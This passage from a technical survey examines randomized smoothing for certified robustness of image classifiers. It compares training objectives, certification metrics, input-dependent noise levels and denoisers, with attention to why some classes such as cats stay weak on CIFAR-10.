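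If that were happening on CIFAR-10, one might expect compact classes to lose accuracy at low noise levels and spread-out classes at high ones. But cats are the worst class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00, so there is no sign of a switch. This is weak evidence, because photographs don't fill balls evenly and Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure how compact each class is. It isn't known whether training on noise expands or shrinks the region a network assigns to cats.

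### Labels that a noise-trained classifier cannot learn

Gao and colleagues account for density by working directly with the training images. Their model places a noise distribution centered on each training image. At any point, the noise-trained classifier adds up the noise densities from each class's images and returns the class with the largest total. This is the density-weighted formula for the best classifier, applied to a finite set of images.

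Consider a training image x that has a different label from all the others. With Gaussian noise, the classifier gets x right only if

Σ exp[−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ_t²)] < 1

where the sum runs over all the other training images x′. The 1 on the right stands for x's own noise, which is densest at x itself. As σ_t grows, more noise arrives from the other images and the sum increases.

Their Theorem 6 gives a critical noise level above which some labellings are impossible. At this level, an image's neighbours can first outweigh its own noise. The first labelling to become impossible is the one in which the most crowded image has a label that no other image shares.

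They illustrate this with nine points in a plane, one negative and eight positive, and noise spread evenly over a disc. When the disc has a radius of 1/8, no point's noise reaches another, and the classifier gets all nine right. When the radius is 2, noise from three positive points reaches the negative one, so positive samples outnumber negative ones there three to one. The classifier is still right on eight of the nine points, but its accuracy on the negative class is zero.

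The critical level for photographs depends on how close together they are. The pixel statistics that Gao and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 imply that two unrelated images are about 16 apart. If all 50,000 training images were that far from each other, the critical level would be about 3.4, well above the noise people normally use. But a single cluster of three near-identical images, each 1.0 from the other two, lowers it to at most 0.85.

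Crossing the critical level need not reduce accuracy, since near-identical photographs usually have the same label. Gao and colleagues point out that accuracy has to fall only if training noise has ruled out the correct labelling. If the classifier can still learn that labelling, it may even need fewer examples to do so.

One experiment tested the idea by giving every MNIST image a random digit as its label and training networks at several noise levels. It was repeated 30 times with new random labels. Without noise, the networks memorized the training labels perfectly every time. With more noise, accuracy on the training images fell steadily, and smoothing lowered it further. Accuracy on test images stayed at about 10%, which is chance level for random digits.

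This fits the theorem, but part of the drop may have another cause. Adding noise changes each image on every pass, so a network takes longer to memorize random labels, yet all the networks were trained for the same 200 passes. The experiment also can't produce a class gap like the one on CIFAR-10, because random labels scatter every class evenly among the others. In the model, a class is harmed most when its images lie among more numerous images of another class, as cat images might lie among images of dogs and other animals.

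## Can a different training objective even out the classes?

A different training objective can raise accuracy on a weak class but may lower it on others. In one experiment, accuracy on cats rose from 60% to 89% while accuracy on dogs fell from 69% to 47%. A milder method raised the worst class's certified accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points and left overall certified accuracy almost unchanged. Both methods target particular classes. Earlier objectives were designed only to bring training closer to the smoothed classifier's behavior, and they tended to reduce accuracy on difficult images.

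### Training closer to the vote

Three methods from 2019 and 2020 address the mismatch between the training loss and the vote. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined smoothing with adversarial training. For each training image x, their method, SmoothAdv, searches within a fixed distance for the changed image x′ that maximizes

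−ln [ E over noise of p(x′ + ε) ]

where p is the probability of the correct class. This is the smoothed loss, with the logarithm outside the average. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack with the logarithm inside and found it ineffective. That version looks for an image that fools the base classifier on typical noisy copies, while SmoothAdv attacks the averaged prediction directly.

SmoothAdv then adds noise to x′ and trains the network on the noisy copies with the ordinary training loss. Because it uses the smoothed loss only to choose the image, part of the mismatch remains. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 still rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

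*MACER* puts the certified radius R into the loss:

loss = −ln [ E over noise of p(x + ε) ] + λ × max(m − R, 0) × 1[the smoothed classifier is correct on x]

Here m is a target radius and λ is the weight of the second term, which pushes R up until it reaches m. The second term is zero for every image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so only the first term can help correct those errors. The method doesn't need to search for adversarial examples, and on ImageNet it took 39% less training time than adversarial training.

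*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), by Jeong and Shin, adds a penalty for inconsistent answers:

loss = training loss + λ × disagreement between the predictions on noisy copies of x

Consistent predictions across noisy copies of an image bring the training loss closer to the smoothed loss, but those predictions can be consistently wrong. If a network gives "dog" 55% and "cat" 45% on every noisy copy of a cat image, the penalty for inconsistency is zero even though every copy is classified as a dog.

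All three papers judged their methods mainly by results for the whole test set, but later comparisons provide some evidence on particular classes. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports certified accuracy on cats of 22.3% after noise-augmented training, 27.1% with SmoothAdv and 27.3% with MACER, at σ = 0.50 and radius 0.5. For birds and deer together, the figures were 29.3%, 30.2% and 29.1%. In the smaller test by Jin and colleagues, SmoothAdv lowered the worst class's certified accuracy from 14% to 12% at the same noise level and radius. So these objectives may raise accuracy on cats a little, but they do not consistently raise it for weak classes.

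### Why average certified radius is a poor goal

Researchers often compare such methods by average certified radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that proposed a method and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim on average certified radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

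A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" is useless, but it can score very well on this measure. With 100,000 votes, its radius is 3.81σ on every frog and zero on every other image, so its average is 0.38σ and its class gap is 100 points. At σ = 3.00 the average is 1.14, more than twice the highest average among the trained networks of Mohapatra and colleagues (0.51).

The ranking of two classifiers can also depend on the number of votes. For two equally common classes and σ = 1, Sun and colleagues compare a classifier that always gives the same answer with one that gets 90% correct votes on every image.

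| Votes per image | Average radius, always the same answer | Average radius, 90% correct votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| Unlimited | no upper limit | 1.28 |

The first classifier has the higher average at 50 votes and at 200 or more, even though it gets half of the images wrong and the second gets them all right.

This happens because the average gives extra weight to easy images. The certified radius grows by about 2.5σ per unit of vote share when the correct class has just over half the votes, but by more than 1,000σ per unit when the vote is nearly unanimous. Below one half it doesn't grow at all, so raising the share of correct votes for a cat image from 10% to 45% adds nothing to the average.

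### What happens to hard images

Most training methods don't maximize average certified radius directly, but Sun and colleagues found that methods with higher averages had gained accuracy on easy images and lost it on hard ones. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1.00. CAT-RS is a 2023 method that uses different losses for easy and hard images.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
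|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-augmented training | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Consistency | 0.757 | 45.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 16.6% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

MACER tripled certified accuracy at radius 2.0 but reduced the share of images classified correctly by 12 percentage points. This is progress for users who need large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but plain noise-augmented training classifies the most images correctly of the methods in the table.

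They also measured how strongly easy and hard images affect the network's weights during training. An image counts as easy here if the correct class gets more than half the votes. In a noise-trained network at σ = 0.50, the average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times as large as that from a hard one. The ratio was 0.78 with the consistency penalty, 1.00 with SmoothAdv and 4.28 with CAT-RS.

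The method in the last row of the table was designed as a demonstration. Partway through training, it discards every image on which the correct class gets less than 40% or 50% of the votes, depending on σ. It then trains more often on the most secure images and searches for noise of the same length that still causes errors. It discarded 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at 0.50 and 42% at 1.00, and achieved the highest average certified radius at all three levels.

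Discarding hard images does not appear to cause the drop in accuracy at moderate noise, based on separate tests of each component. At σ = 0.50, discarding alone gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 65.7% and 68.7% for the two noise-trained baselines that Sun and colleagues list, presumably because the network would have misclassified the discarded images anyway. Searching for adversarial noise alone gave 63.4%. At σ = 1.00, discarding alone did reduce accuracy, from 51.5% to 46.8%.

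A training objective can also improve certified robustness without lowering accuracy. On ImageNet at σ = 1.00, CAT-RS matched the 43.6% accuracy of noise-augmented training and certified more images at every radius tested.

### From hard images to hard classes

Sun and colleagues did not report results by class, so the conclusions here about cats are inferences. Weak classes have more hard images, and Mohapatra and colleagues' classifiers misclassified about 78% of test cats at σ = 1.00. If the proportion is similar during training, MACER's radius term has no effect on most cat images, and a method that discards hard images probably discards a larger share of cats than of ships.

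In measurements by Xin and colleagues, however, MACER and SmoothAdv certified slightly more cats at radius 0.5 than noise-augmented training did. Both findings could be true, because certified accuracy at radius 0.5 counts only images with a clear majority. A method can therefore increase the certified radii of easier cat images while losing the majority vote on harder ones. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the full distribution of vote shares instead of average certified radius. Plotting that distribution separately for each class would show whether this is happening with cats.

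### A bound on the worst class's error

Jin and colleagues start from the worst class's error rate instead of the average error rate. They use a confusion matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the share of class j's images that the smoothed classifier labels as class i. They set the diagonal, which would hold the share of images labeled correctly, to zero, so each column adds up to one class's error rate. The largest column sum is the worst class's error rate.

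Their argument has three steps:

1. An earlier theorem limits how much larger the confusion matrix can be on new data than on the training data. It applies to classifiers with random weights and measures a matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
2. Jin and colleagues extend this theorem to smoothed classifiers. They require the correct class to win by a margin γ, and they assume that, at least half the time, random changes to the weights and the input move the network's outputs by less than γ/8.
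3. For any matrix with c columns and c rows, the largest column sum is at most √c times the largest singular value. This turns the limit on the whole matrix into a limit on the worst class.

The result is

worst-class error ≤ μ × s + complexity term

where s is the largest singular value of the training confusion matrix and μ is at most √c, or about 3.2 for ten classes. The complexity term grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images. It includes the product of every layer's squared stretch factor, so for the 110-layer network in their experiments it is probably far too large to guarantee a useful error rate. The bound is better read as a reason to reduce s.

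Jin and colleagues call s the largest eigenvalue, which is correct only for some matrices, such as symmetric ones. If the classifier labels 60% of cats as dogs and makes no other mistakes, all the eigenvalues are zero, but the largest singular value is 0.6. Their algorithm computes the singular value, so this affects the method's name more than how it works.

A more serious concern is how well s tracks the worst class. Jin and colleagues simulated 10,000 random confusion matrices for each of several sizes and found μ close to 1. But random matrices have similar error rates in every column, which is the case where a worst-class method is least needed. Suppose a ten-class classifier makes no errors on nine classes and misclassifies 60% of the tenth, with the errors spread evenly over the other labels. Then s is 0.2 and μ has to be 3. If the classifier instead misclassifies 20% of every class,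 again evenly, s is also 0.2, so the penalty is the same in both cases.

It works better when most of a class's errors go to the same wrong label. If the 60% of the tenth class's images that are misclassified all get the same wrong label, s rises to 0.6. It therefore suits CIFAR-10, where cats and dogs are easy to confuse.

### Does the penalty help the worst class?

In each pass through the data, the method computes the confusion matrix on the training images, using 100 noisy copies of each. It then calculates how much s would change if each entry changed slightly. These sensitivities become extra weights in the loss, so a misclassified image counts for more if its type of error has a large effect on s. The network still learns from individual noisy copies, as in noise-augmented training.

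Jin and colleagues trained their baseline CIFAR-10 networks for ten more passes with this penalty. The table shows the change for the noise-trained ones.

| σ | Radius | Overall certified accuracy, before → after | Worst class, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 71.4% → 71.8% | 38% → 46% |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 58.6% → 59.4% | 26% → 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% → 60.0% | 32% → 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 42.8% → 43.8% | 20% → 24% |
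| 0.50 | 0.50 | 41.4% → 41.2% | 14% → 20% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 23.4% → 23.6% | 2% → 4% |

The worst class improved in every row, and overall certified accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The method also improved SmoothAdv networks. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.50, for example, the worst class rose from 22% to 28% while overall certified accuracy stayed at 50.0%. Four existing methods for evening out robustness, designed for networks without smoothing, did less well. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, the worst class reached 32% to 36% with these methods and 42% with the new penalty.

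With 50 test images per class, a gain of 10 points means only five more images. Rows with the same σ use the same network and images, so they are not independent evidence. The comparison also lacks a network trained for ten more passes without any penalty, so some of the gain could come from the additional training. The consistent direction makes a real improvement likely, but its size is uncertain.

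On Tiny-ImageNet, the certified accuracy of the class that was originally the worst rose by 6 points at radius zero and by 2 points at radius 0.15. Overall certified accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points at these radii. Jin and colleagues followed only that class, so another of the 200 may have become the worst.

### Putting a price on particular mistakes

Xin and colleagues let the user decide which errors matter. A cost matrix gives a cost to each kind of mistake, such as labelling a malignant tumour as benign, and a zero to mistakes that the user is willing to ignore. The certificate then only has to rule out the costly ones:

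R_cost = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(largest vote share of any costly class)]

Suppose σ = 0.5 and a photograph of a cat gets 60% of its votes for "cat", 35% for "frog" and 5% for "dog". The ordinary theorem certifies a radius of 0.16, because "frog" could overtake "cat" beyond that. If only a misclassification as "dog" matters, the radius is 0.47. The network is the same in both cases, but the second radius is larger because it rules out only a change to "dog". An attacker within that distance may still be able to change the prediction to "frog".

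They also propose a training method, Margin-CS, which adds two terms to the noise-augmented training loss. One rewards larger certified radii on ordinary classes, and the other rewards larger cost-sensitive radii on the classes the user wants to protect. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.50 when misclassifying a cat as any other class is the only costly mistake.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Cats certified at radius 0.5 |
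|---|---|---|
| Noise-augmented training | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Noise-augmented training, more weight on cats | 64.2% | 50.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 66.9% | 27.1% |
| SmoothAdv, more weight on cats | 66.1% | 53.5% |
| MACER | 65.9% | 27.3% |
| Margin-CS | 67.5% | 54.8% |

Most of the gain comes from giving cats more weight, which takes no new theory. Xin and colleagues say that a weight of 1.1 worked best in nearly all cases, but 10% more weight seems too little to double the number of certified cats. A possible explanation is that their formula adds the average loss on cats to the average loss on all other images. Since cats are only a tenth of the data, each cat would then count about ten times as much as any other image. But Xin and colleagues also say that a weight of 1 reproduces ordinary training, which would not be true if the two averages were taken separately.

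Protecting cats against a single kind of mistake is easier. When the only mistake treated as harmful was labeling a cat as a dog, Margin-CS certified 92.4% of cats at radius 0.5, compared with 50.4% for noise-augmented training.

The method also helped on HAM10k, a collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. Xin and colleagues penalized labeling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. The share of malignant lesions that the smoothed classifier detected rose from 15.0% with noise-augmented training to 41.3%, and the certified share rose from 11.8% to 34.4%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (82.9% and 83.2%), because most of the lesions are benign. The classifier still missed more than half of the malignant lesions, which makes it unfit for diagnosis.

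### Fewer errors or different errors?

On CIFAR-10, Margin-CS mostly replaced one weak class with another. Compared with MACER, it reduced the error rate on unperturbed images of cats from 40.1% to 11.1%. But the share of dogs labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, and the total error rate on dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. Overall accuracy improved slightly, but the gap between the two classes grew from 9 points in favour of dogs to 42 points in favour of cats. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because their cost matrix assigned no penalty to errors on dogs, and they suggest more balanced methods as future work.

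This trade-off is expected from reweighting. Suppose a noisy image could show either a cat or a dog, and q is the probability that it shows a cat. If each cat counts w times as much as a dog in training, the best classifier predicts "cat" whenever q is above 1/(1 + w). With equal weights the threshold is 50%, and with w = 10 it is about 9%. The weight moves the boundary between the classes but doesn't make noisy cats and dogs easier to tell apart. If they are hard to distinguish, most of the accuracy gained on cats is lost on dogs.

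Stronger emphasis on cats eventually costs overall accuracy too. Xin and colleagues varied the weight of the two added terms in Margin-CS together.

| Weight of the added terms | Overall accuracy | Cats certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 22% |
| 2 | 68% | 45% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% |
| 4 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 60% | 76% |
| 6 | 58% | 81% |

Average accuracy on the other nine classes must have fallen by at least 10 points between the first and last rows, whatever the exact accuracy on cats was.

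Overall accuracy fell more on ImageNet. Protecting street signs raised their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 58% to 84%, but overall accuracy fell from 58.4% to 53.4%. Street signs are one class in 1,000, so nearly all of that five-point loss fell on other classes, although Xin and colleagues describe overall performance as largely preserved. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a self-driving car, but it isn't a way to even out accuracy across all 1,000 classes.

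The eigenvalue penalty is more promising for narrowing the gap, because it covers all the classes and its weights are updated as their errors change. On CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues reported the lowest certified accuracy among all ten classes before and after adding the penalty, so a gain means that every class ended above the old minimum. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, the worst class gained at least 10 points while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%, so the other nine classes lost at least 1.1 points each on average. The spread of certified accuracy across classes also narrowed at radius 0.12 for all three noise levels. But a large gap remained, with the worst class at 42% against 60% overall. Jin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 only up to σ = 0.50, so it is unknown whether the penalty would help at σ = 1.00, where the class gap is widest.

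## Can a variable noise level or a denoiser avoid the problem?

Varying the noise level from image to image left the spread of accuracy across classes unchanged in the one experiment that measured it. Denoisers raise average accuracy considerably at low noise levels, but the evidence for them is averaged over all classes. A simple example shows that even a perfect denoiser can leave a large gap in accuracy between classes.

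### Why σ should depend on the image, and why the usual proof then fails

Images in compact decision regions need a small σ, but a larger σ can give other images larger certificates. In the earlier example of balls of radius 1 and 2 in 50 dimensions, the smaller ball's region has disappeared at σ = 0.15. With σ = 0.10 around the smaller ball and σ = 0.20 around the larger one, both centres would keep their class, with certified radii of about 0.37 and 0.74.

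The smaller class would still have smaller certificates, since 100,000 votes can't certify a radius above 3.81σ. A variable σ could therefore even out accuracy without evening out robustness.

The usual formula is not valid for a classifier whose σ varies with the input. Its proof assumes the same σ at both the original and the altered image, but an attacker who alters the image may also change σ. Suppose σ is 0.10 at the centre of the smaller ball and 0.15 at a point 0.01 away. The formula certifies a radius of 0.37 at the centre, but a move of 0.01 changes the predicted class because the ball's decision region disappears at σ = 0.15.

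Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found this mistake in three earlier methods, which chose the σ that gave the largest certified radius for each test image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the same criticism of noise that depends on the input.

### A certificate for two different noise levels

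Súkeník and colleagues also derived a valid certificate. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at the attacked input x + δ. If the two are equal, the least robust base classifier has a flat boundary. If they differ, the ratio of the two noise densities also depends on the distance from x, and the boundary becomes a sphere. When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the worst case gives the rival class a ball centred at

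x + δ × σ₀² / (σ₀² − σ₁²)

When σ₁ is larger, class A's region is a ball and the rival class's region is everything outside it. The probability that noise lands in a ball has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it from the non-central chi-squared distribution.

In high dimensions, even a small difference between σ₀ and σ₁ rules out any certificate. Noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 27.7 at σ = 0.50 and about 24.9 at σ = 0.45. Both distances vary so little that the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap. A base classifier could return A for inputs more than 26.3 from the image and B for closer ones. Without any change to the image, A would then win practically every vote at σ = 0.50 and B at σ = 0.45.

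The table gives the lowest ratio σ₁/σ₀ at which a certificate is possible at all, according to Súkeník and colleagues.

| Dataset | A gets 90% of votes | A gets 99% | A gets 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (256 by 256 pixels) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.50 and 99.9% of the votes, the ordinary theorem certifies a radius of 1.55. With a variable σ, certifying even a radius of 1.0 requires σ to stay above 0.477 everywhere within that distance of the image. The real requirement is stricter, because this limit leaves out the effect of the attack.

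To turn this into a procedure, Súkeník and colleagues limit how fast σ can change:

|ln σ(x₀) − ln σ(x₁)| ≤ r × ‖x₀ − x₁‖

At distance R from the image, σ then lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). The certified radius is the largest R at which A keeps its majority at both extremes. It cannot exceed the ordinary radius for the same σ and vote share, so any benefit must come from a better choice of σ.

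### Class-wise results with a variable σ

Súkeník and colleagues let σ depend on how crowded the training data are around an image:

σ(x) = σ_b × exp( r × [average distance to the 20 nearest training images − m] )

Here σ_b is a base level and m is a constant, set to 5 for CIFAR-10. They reason that dense clusters are more likely to lie near a decision boundary, so images there should get less noise.

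Their main CIFAR-10 comparison used r = 0.01, which lets σ change by about 1% per unit of distance. At that rate, halving σ takes a distance of 69, but no two valid CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart.

They measured the standard deviation of class-wise accuracy, averaged over eight runs. This measure differs from the class gap, but it also grows when accuracy differs more between classes.

| Base level σ_b | CIFAR-10, constant σ | CIFAR-10, variable σ | MNIST, constant σ | MNIST, variable σ |
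|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 7.6 points | 7.6 points | 0.75 points | 0.78 points |
| 0.25 | 9.7 points | 9.9 points | 0.78 points | 0.78 points |
| 0.50 | 12.2 points | 12.0 points | 0.93 points | 0.93 points |

Súkeník and colleagues conclude that a variable σ did not significantly change the spread. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly either. The variable σ did certify some images at larger radii when the base level was 0.12 or 0.25, but at 0.50 it generally did worse than a constant σ. Numerical problems kept them from applying the method to ImageNet.

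This is the only direct evidence on whether a variable σ helps weak classes. Because σ hardly varies here, the result doesn't rule out a benefit from larger differences in σ.

They also tested a dataset built to suit their formula, with one class inside a narrow cone. In two dimensions, accuracy rose from 94.3% with a constant σ of 0.5 to 96.0% with a variable σ and a base level of 0.4. With a base level of 0.5, the variable σ also gave 94.3%, so lower noise may explain the gain. In 400 dimensions, where they reduced r from 0.2 to 0.005, accuracy was 62.3% with or without a variable σ.

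### Choosing σ with a second smoothed classifier

A classifier can avoid these limits by keeping σ constant around each image and changing it only further away. Lei Wang and colleagues tried this in 2021 by storing a region and its σ for each test image as it arrived. But Súkeník and colleagues point out that the classifier's answers then depend on the order in which the images arrive. If a face-recognition system at a door restarted, an attacker could exploit the differences between its old and new regions.

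Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid storing anything by treating the choice of σ as a classification problem of its own. On CIFAR-10, their method works as follows:

1. Add noise at a fixed level of 1.0 to many copies of the image and denoise each copy. An estimator network then votes for σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0.
2. Apply the usual theorem to this vote, which gives a radius within which the choice of σ stays the same.
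3. Add noise at the chosen level to fresh copies, classify them, and certify a radius for the class.
4. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

Within that radius σ is constant, so the two noise distributions have the same width. Splitting the permitted failure probability equally between the two certificates barely reduces the certified radius. Sun and colleagues calculate that it falls only from 2.290 to 2.288 when σ = 1.0 and the winning class gets 99% of 100,000 votes.

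The method's flexibility seems to come from the constant σ, although they attribute it to a proof based on Lipschitz constants instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Either proof works when the noise distributions have equal width.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Multiscale method comes from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), by Jeong and Shin, and uses the largest σ that yields a certificate. The last two rows include fine-tuning, but the rows with a fixed σ do not.

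| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual randomized smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline 15.6% improvement over Multiscale at radius 0.5 is a relative figure, equal to six percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the dual method at every radius in the table up to 1.25. The dual method's advantage is that it works over a wider range of radii. A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing beyond a radius of about 1.6 with the 10,000 votes used here, and a fixed σ of 1.0 misclassifies more than half the unperturbed images. On ImageNet, the dual method certified 60.6% at radius 0.5, against 55.8% for Multiscale,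 but only 17.0% at radius 2.0, against 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.0.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds with an estimated σ, compared with 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ. Training the estimator also requires finding the best σ for each training image, which took six hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and 42 hours on 128 processors for ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues did not evaluate the method by class, and a better average does not show that the gap between classes is smaller. The method could help cats by assigning their images a low σ. But the estimator that chooses σ is itself a smoothed classifier with a noise level of 1.0, so the region of images to which it assigns a low σ may shrink too.

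The estimator's training may not correct this. Sun and colleagues discard training images that get no certificate at any noise level, which probably removes more cats than ships. For the remaining images, the training target for each level is proportional to exp(R), where R is the certified radius at that level. An image with a radius of 0.2 at σ = 0.25 and no certificate at the other two levels has targets of 38%, 31% and 31%, so training only slightly favours the one level that gives a certificate.

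### Denoising each noisy copy

Another approach leaves an existing classifier untouched and removes the noise before the classifier sees the image. For each vote, denoised smoothing takes three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the image.
2. Pass the noisy copy through a denoiser, a network trained to remove such noise.
3. Classify the result with the existing classifier.

The vote count and the certificate are the same as before. Salman, Sun and colleagues (*Denoised Smoothing*, 2020) trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained to preserve the classifier's label worked better than one trained to restore the pixel values. The method doesn't require access to the classifier's internals, and Salman, Sun and colleagues used it to certify commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

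The table gives their certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

| Base classifier | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier, no denoiser | 4% | 3% |
| With a denoiser, no access to the classifier's internals | 31% | 20% |
| With a denoiser, full access | 33% | 41% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 52% | 45% |

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Its training inputs have the form

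√α × image + √(1 − α) × noise

where α falls as the noise gets stronger. Dividing by √α gives the image plus noise of variance (1 − α)/α. To use the model for smoothing, one finds the α for which σ² = (1 − α)/α, multiplies the noisy copy by √α, and runs the model once.

Diffusion models work well as denoisers partly because they train on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an existing classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% of images denoised by a model trained on the full range.

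Without retraining, the combination of denoiser and classifier certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier result that Carlini and colleagues list. On CIFAR-10, their classifier was right on 97.9% of clean images. With denoising and a vote, its accuracy was 88.1% at σ = 0.25, 77.0% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.0, while the noise-trained networks of Mohapatra and colleagues got about 75%, 64% and 47%. At σ = 1.0, where those networks had their widest accuracy gap between classes, the denoiser gave almost no advantage in average accuracy.

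Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models "hallucinate" under heavy noise, filling in features of the wrong class. Running all the denoising steps gave sharper images than a single step, but the images had more invented detail and the classifier did worse on them. A multi-step method that adds no new noise along the way raised accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8% for one CIFAR-10 classifier and from 50.8% to 54.0% for another.

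The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between clean and denoised versions of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images grew steadily with σ. They propose retraining the classifier on badly denoised images, which gives up the advantage of using an existing classifier unchanged. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead changes the denoising process. It starts from pure noise, guides the diffusion model towards the input over several steps, and certifies the whole sequence as one random procedure.

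### The denoiser and classifier form a new base classifier

Salman and colleagues stress that the certificate applies to the denoiser and classifier together, not to the original classifier. If D is the denoiser and h the classifier, the base classifier is

f(z) = h(D(z))

Its decision region for cats contains every input that D turns into an image that h labels "cat". This region can have a very different shape from h's own region for cats.

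For example, suppose h labels only a ball of radius 10 around a photograph as "cat". Smoothing h alone at σ = 0.25 would eliminate this region. If D moves the noisy copies back into the ball, f labels them "cat", and "cat" wins the vote. A denoiser can thus prevent shrinkage much as noise-augmented training does, by extending the base classifier's regions to cover noisy images. The theory of shrinking regions still applies, but to the regions of f.

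The denoiser may not extend every class's region equally. The denoiser with the lowest possible squared error returns the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by how likely each one is. It therefore moves ambiguous inputs towards the more common kinds of image.

This effect can be large, as in the earlier three-cluster dataset, which has the central class at 0 and the split class at −a and 9a. A classifier trained on clean points gets every point right, even after smoothing with σ = 2a. Putting the ideal denoiser in front of it widens the central class's region from (−0.5a, 4.5a) to (−1.39a, 5.31a). The correct class then gets 42.3% of the votes at −a, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies that cluster. Its accuracy is 100% on the central class and 20% on the split class, the same as after perfect noise-augmented training.

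Whether this happens with photographs is unknown, because Salman, Carlini, Hedayatnia and their colleagues judge their methods by accuracy over the whole test set, which can hide low accuracy on one class. Carlini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier reached 91.2% at σ = 0.25 after fine-tuning. In principle, nine perfect classes and a tenth with 12% accuracy would give the same average.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

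Lin and colleagues dispense with both the denoiser and noise-augmented training. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing (2026), estimates the vote from the network's behaviour at the clean image:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and calculate how its internal features respond to very small changes.
2. Assume that the features respond to the smoothing noise in the same proportion. The class scores then approximately follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the clean image's scores.
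3. Approximate the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1.
4. Draw samples from this distribution, count how often the predicted class comes first, and put a lower bound on that share into σΦ⁻¹(p).

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 samples per image.

| Method | Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Time per image |
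|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | Clean images | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.8 s |
| Ordinary smoothing | Noisy images | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 s |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | Clean images | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 s |

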